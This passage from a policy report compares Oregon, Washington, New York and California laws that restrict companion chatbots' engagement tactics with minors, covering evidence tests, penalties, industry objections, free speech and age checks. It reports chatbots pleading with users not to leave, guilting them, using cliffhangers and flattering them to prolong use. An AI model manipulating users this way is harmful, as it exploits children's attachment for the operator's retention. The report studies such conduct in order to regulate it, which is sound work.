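| Random collectible | Banned | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| "Please don't go" | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Reminder to return | Probably allowed | Banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Praise for homework | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
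| Remembered bad news | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned | Blocked by default |

It is unclear whether Oregon's law covers the badge, because the app, not the character, awards it. In California, a streak arguably meets the test of suggesting that a child "needs to return frequently", but the law restricts what the chatbot does, and a badge on a profile page may not count as something the chatbot does.

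In Oregon, the legality of praise for homework depends on whether the operator designed the praise as a system. In New York, it depends on how a court reads "flattery", which the law does not define. The word ordinarily implies insincerity or excess, so true and modest praise should be safe, but a cautious operator might still remove it.

The plea to stay is the only tactic that all four laws clearly ban. They are much less clear about the cliffhanger, a hint of unfinished news, which was the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A cliffhanger arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy, so Oregon's rule on parting messages probably allows it. New York bans emotional appeals, but a cliffhanger may not count as one. Washington and California could treat it as discouraging a break.

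### Proving purpose, effect or output

The laws use three kinds of test, based on why an operator did something (purpose), what it caused (effect) or what the chatbot wrote (output). Oregon's reward clause depends on purpose. Washington's general description of manipulative techniques depends on effect, though some of its examples also require a design or purpose. Most of New York's and California's rules concern output.

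To prove purpose, a regulator or plaintiff would need training objectives, design documents and the measures the company used to judge a feature. Chai's published method would be unusually good evidence, because it labels a reply as a success if the user keeps talking. Most operators would say they added a streak because users find it fun, but their launch decisions might contradict this. If a company tested two card features and kept the one that increased time in the app instead of the one users enjoyed more, it would have difficulty arguing that its purpose was enjoyment.

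Randomised A/B tests are the best evidence of effect. Suppose an operator gave a streak badge to 10,000 teenagers chosen at random and withheld it from another 10,000, and 33% of the first group came back on day 30, compared with 30% of the second. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the badge almost certainly brought people back. To prove that it also prolonged an *emotional* relationship, as Washington requires, the operator would have had to measure attachment too, for example by asking how sad users felt when conversations ended, as Kirk and colleagues did.

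An operator can avoid creating evidence for an effect test by not running experiments, and its staff can learn to leave retention out of memos that could be used in a purpose test. An output test depends less on the operator's records because a regulator can collect its own evidence.

The regulator could open accounts registered to teenagers, say goodbye many times and count how often the app pleads with the user to stay, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with simulated users. If an app pleaded after 2% of goodbyes, a test of 200 goodbyes would produce four pleas on average and have about a 2% chance of producing none. If it pleaded after 0.1% of goodbyes, the same test would have an 82% chance of producing none. Sampling real chats would find rarer faults but would mean reading children's private conversations.

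De Freitas and colleagues' two raters agreed on how to classify almost every chatbot reply to a goodbye, which suggests that regulators could consistently apply a ban on making users feel guilty for leaving. Nobody has shown similar agreement about "excessive praise". A regulator could test this by having several people rate the same messages independently. If they often disagreed, penalising an operator for borderline cases would be unfair.

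| Law | Who can enforce it | Main financial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Individuals who suffer an injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington | The attorney general and injured individuals, through the Consumer Protection Act | The law itself sets no amount |
| New York | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, restitution and surrendered profits |
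| Adam's Law | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Up to $15,000 per affected child in public cases |

Oregon's purpose test is hard to enforce through the private lawsuits the state relies on. A family would need to show a loss of money or property or some other injury, and then obtain the company's internal documents through the court to prove purpose. A child who paid for random cards has lost money, but one who only kept up a streak would have to show some other injury, even though streaks may bring more children back.

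New York's attorney general could investigate more easily, but the law doesn't define a "violation". If each banned message is a violation, four pleas in a test could cost an operator up to $100,000. If each feature is a violation, the maximum would be $25,000 however many children received the pleas. A court can also order an operator to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, which could cost a large company more than either penalty.

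### Vague words and lost benefits

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" will lead to lawsuits about tone, context and intent. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, expects operators to respond by restricting harmless conversations. It wants objective, testable rules about product features.

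The Reason Foundation's criticism of "excessive praise" is fair, but a ban on points or random cards is the kind of product rule it recommends, since anyone can check whether an app hands out cards. The foundation also proposed a defence for operators that disclose that the chatbot is an AI and have a crisis procedure. The proposed wording excludes the sections on sexual content and manipulative engagement, so the defence would not solve the problem with "excessive praise".

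New York's wording has drawn the same objection. Gluck told the Associated Press that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The attorney general can issue rules, and it would help a great deal if they included examples of permitted and forbidden behavior. Hochul signed the law only nine weeks before it takes effect, so operators may have to make changes before such rules exist.

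A stronger objection is that children could lose useful tools. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed the New York bill in its letter *S 9051/A 10379* (2026). It warned that limits on personalisation and emotional expression would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. It added that a ban on encouraging isolation could prohibit ordinary public health advice, such as staying at home with an infection.

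The Business Council, a New York business lobby, argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that students from poorer households, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew their tools.

Some of these objections concern earlier versions of the bill. The Business Council opposed a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for individuals to sue, neither of which is in the final law. But the rule on flattery became broader. The version CCIA quoted applied only when a chatbot put flattery above the user's safety, a condition that is not in the enacted rule.

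Much tutoring is still possible under these rules, because a chatbot doesn't have to flatter a pupil or pretend to be her friend to explain fractions. Tutoring that relies on memory is more difficult. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has dyslexia, New York's rule appears to stop it from using that to adapt his reading exercises on Tuesday, because dyslexia is a health or personal matter.

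New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe because, unlike the one in Adam's Law, it has no safety exception. If a girl says on Monday that she wants to hurt herself, the chatbot may need that information to understand a vague message on Tuesday. New York should adopt the same exception as Adam's Law. The rule would still stop a companion from using a child's secrets to seem closer to her.

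FPF points out that Washington's law doesn't define "trusted adult" and that its rule on secrecy may be hard to apply where there is family conflict or abuse. If a girl asks whether she must tell her violent father that she has called a helpline, the safe answer may be no. California expressly allows chatbots to give children information and resources about abuse and other unsafe circumstances.

CCIA also proposed that New York protect only children under 13 and let teenagers use a wider range of material. A 16-year-old needs more freedom than a 7-year-old, but this change would remove most of the law's value. The most popular chatbots already set a minimum age of 13, so the law would mainly protect children who are not officially allowed to use them.

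### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that California's first reward ban restricted speech. This objection applies more strongly to a ban on flattery or personal opinions, which restricts what the chatbot says, than to a ban on random cards, which an operator can obey by changing only how the app distributes virtual items. Oregon's clause restricts both because it covers affirmations as well as rewards.

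States can reply that they are protecting children from a commercial product that imitates affection, and that adults remain free to use it. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. All of these rules would be easier to defend if other courts agreed. Otherwise, a narrow ban on chatbots pleading with users not to leave would probably be safer from legal challenge than New York's ban on every personal opinion, which could cover a chatbot's view of a novel a pupil is reading.

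The California, Washington and New York laws provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest can survive. Oregon's law has no such clause, so its reward ban is less certain to survive a successful challenge to another section, although courts can sometimes keep the rest of a law in force without one.

### Age checks for adults and moves to other apps

New York allows an operator to provide the banned features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Adults who want a companion with opinions and a memory must therefore go through an age check. The Business Council argued that this contradicts another part of the law, which defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. The two parts are compatible, because an operator must both lack that knowledge and have done the check, but the definition gives the misleading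 impression that not knowing is enough.

The law partly limits how intrusive age checks can be. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. An operator can also avoid checking anyone by removing the twelve features for all users, which might suit a homework assistant but would make most companion apps unviable.

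The Reason Foundation thinks Washington's law also encourages operators to check ages, because their duties grow once they know a user is a minor. But the law could easily discourage checks, because an operator whose chatbot isn't directed to minors has fewer duties if it never learns that a user is one. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard makes deliberate ignorance riskier, without requiring every adult to prove their age.

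CCIA also warned that New York's rules could push minors towards foreign or underground companion apps. This is plausible, because a few teenagers on Reddit described trying similar sites when Character.AI changed, and New York will find it hard to collect a penalty from a small company abroad.

The risk of displacement probably differs between rules. A teenager who is attached to a character may look for a replacement if it stops behaving like a friend, but she has much less reason to leave if she only loses a streak badge, because she can continue the same conversation with the same character. If displacement is the main worry, a reward ban is the safer first step, even though it does less to address attachment.

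### Court challenges and federal law

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the Oregon, Washington or New York chatbot laws in court. However, the trade group NetChoice has brought two lawsuits over New York's social media laws that could affect the chatbot laws.

*NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice is suing to block the SAFE for Kids Act on First Amendment grounds. The chatbot law borrows that act's rules for checking ages. A NetChoice win would weaken the legal case for those checks but would not automatically end them, because the chatbot law sets its own requirements if the borrowed rules are not in effect.

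The other suit, filed on 13 November, concerns mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the group's argument that the state cannot force websites to deliver its messages. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group cited a similar Colorado measure that a court had blocked. The argument against forced messages threatens compulsory notices more than bans on rewards or guilt. A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend than a mental health warning because it states an undisputed fact. Advice to take a break falls between the two.

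Congress could also override state rules by passing a statute that pre-empts, or replaces, them. It had passed no such statute for companion chatbots by early December. ABC News reports that President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but a warning does not cancel a state law. Operators therefore had less than a month to prepare for all three laws.
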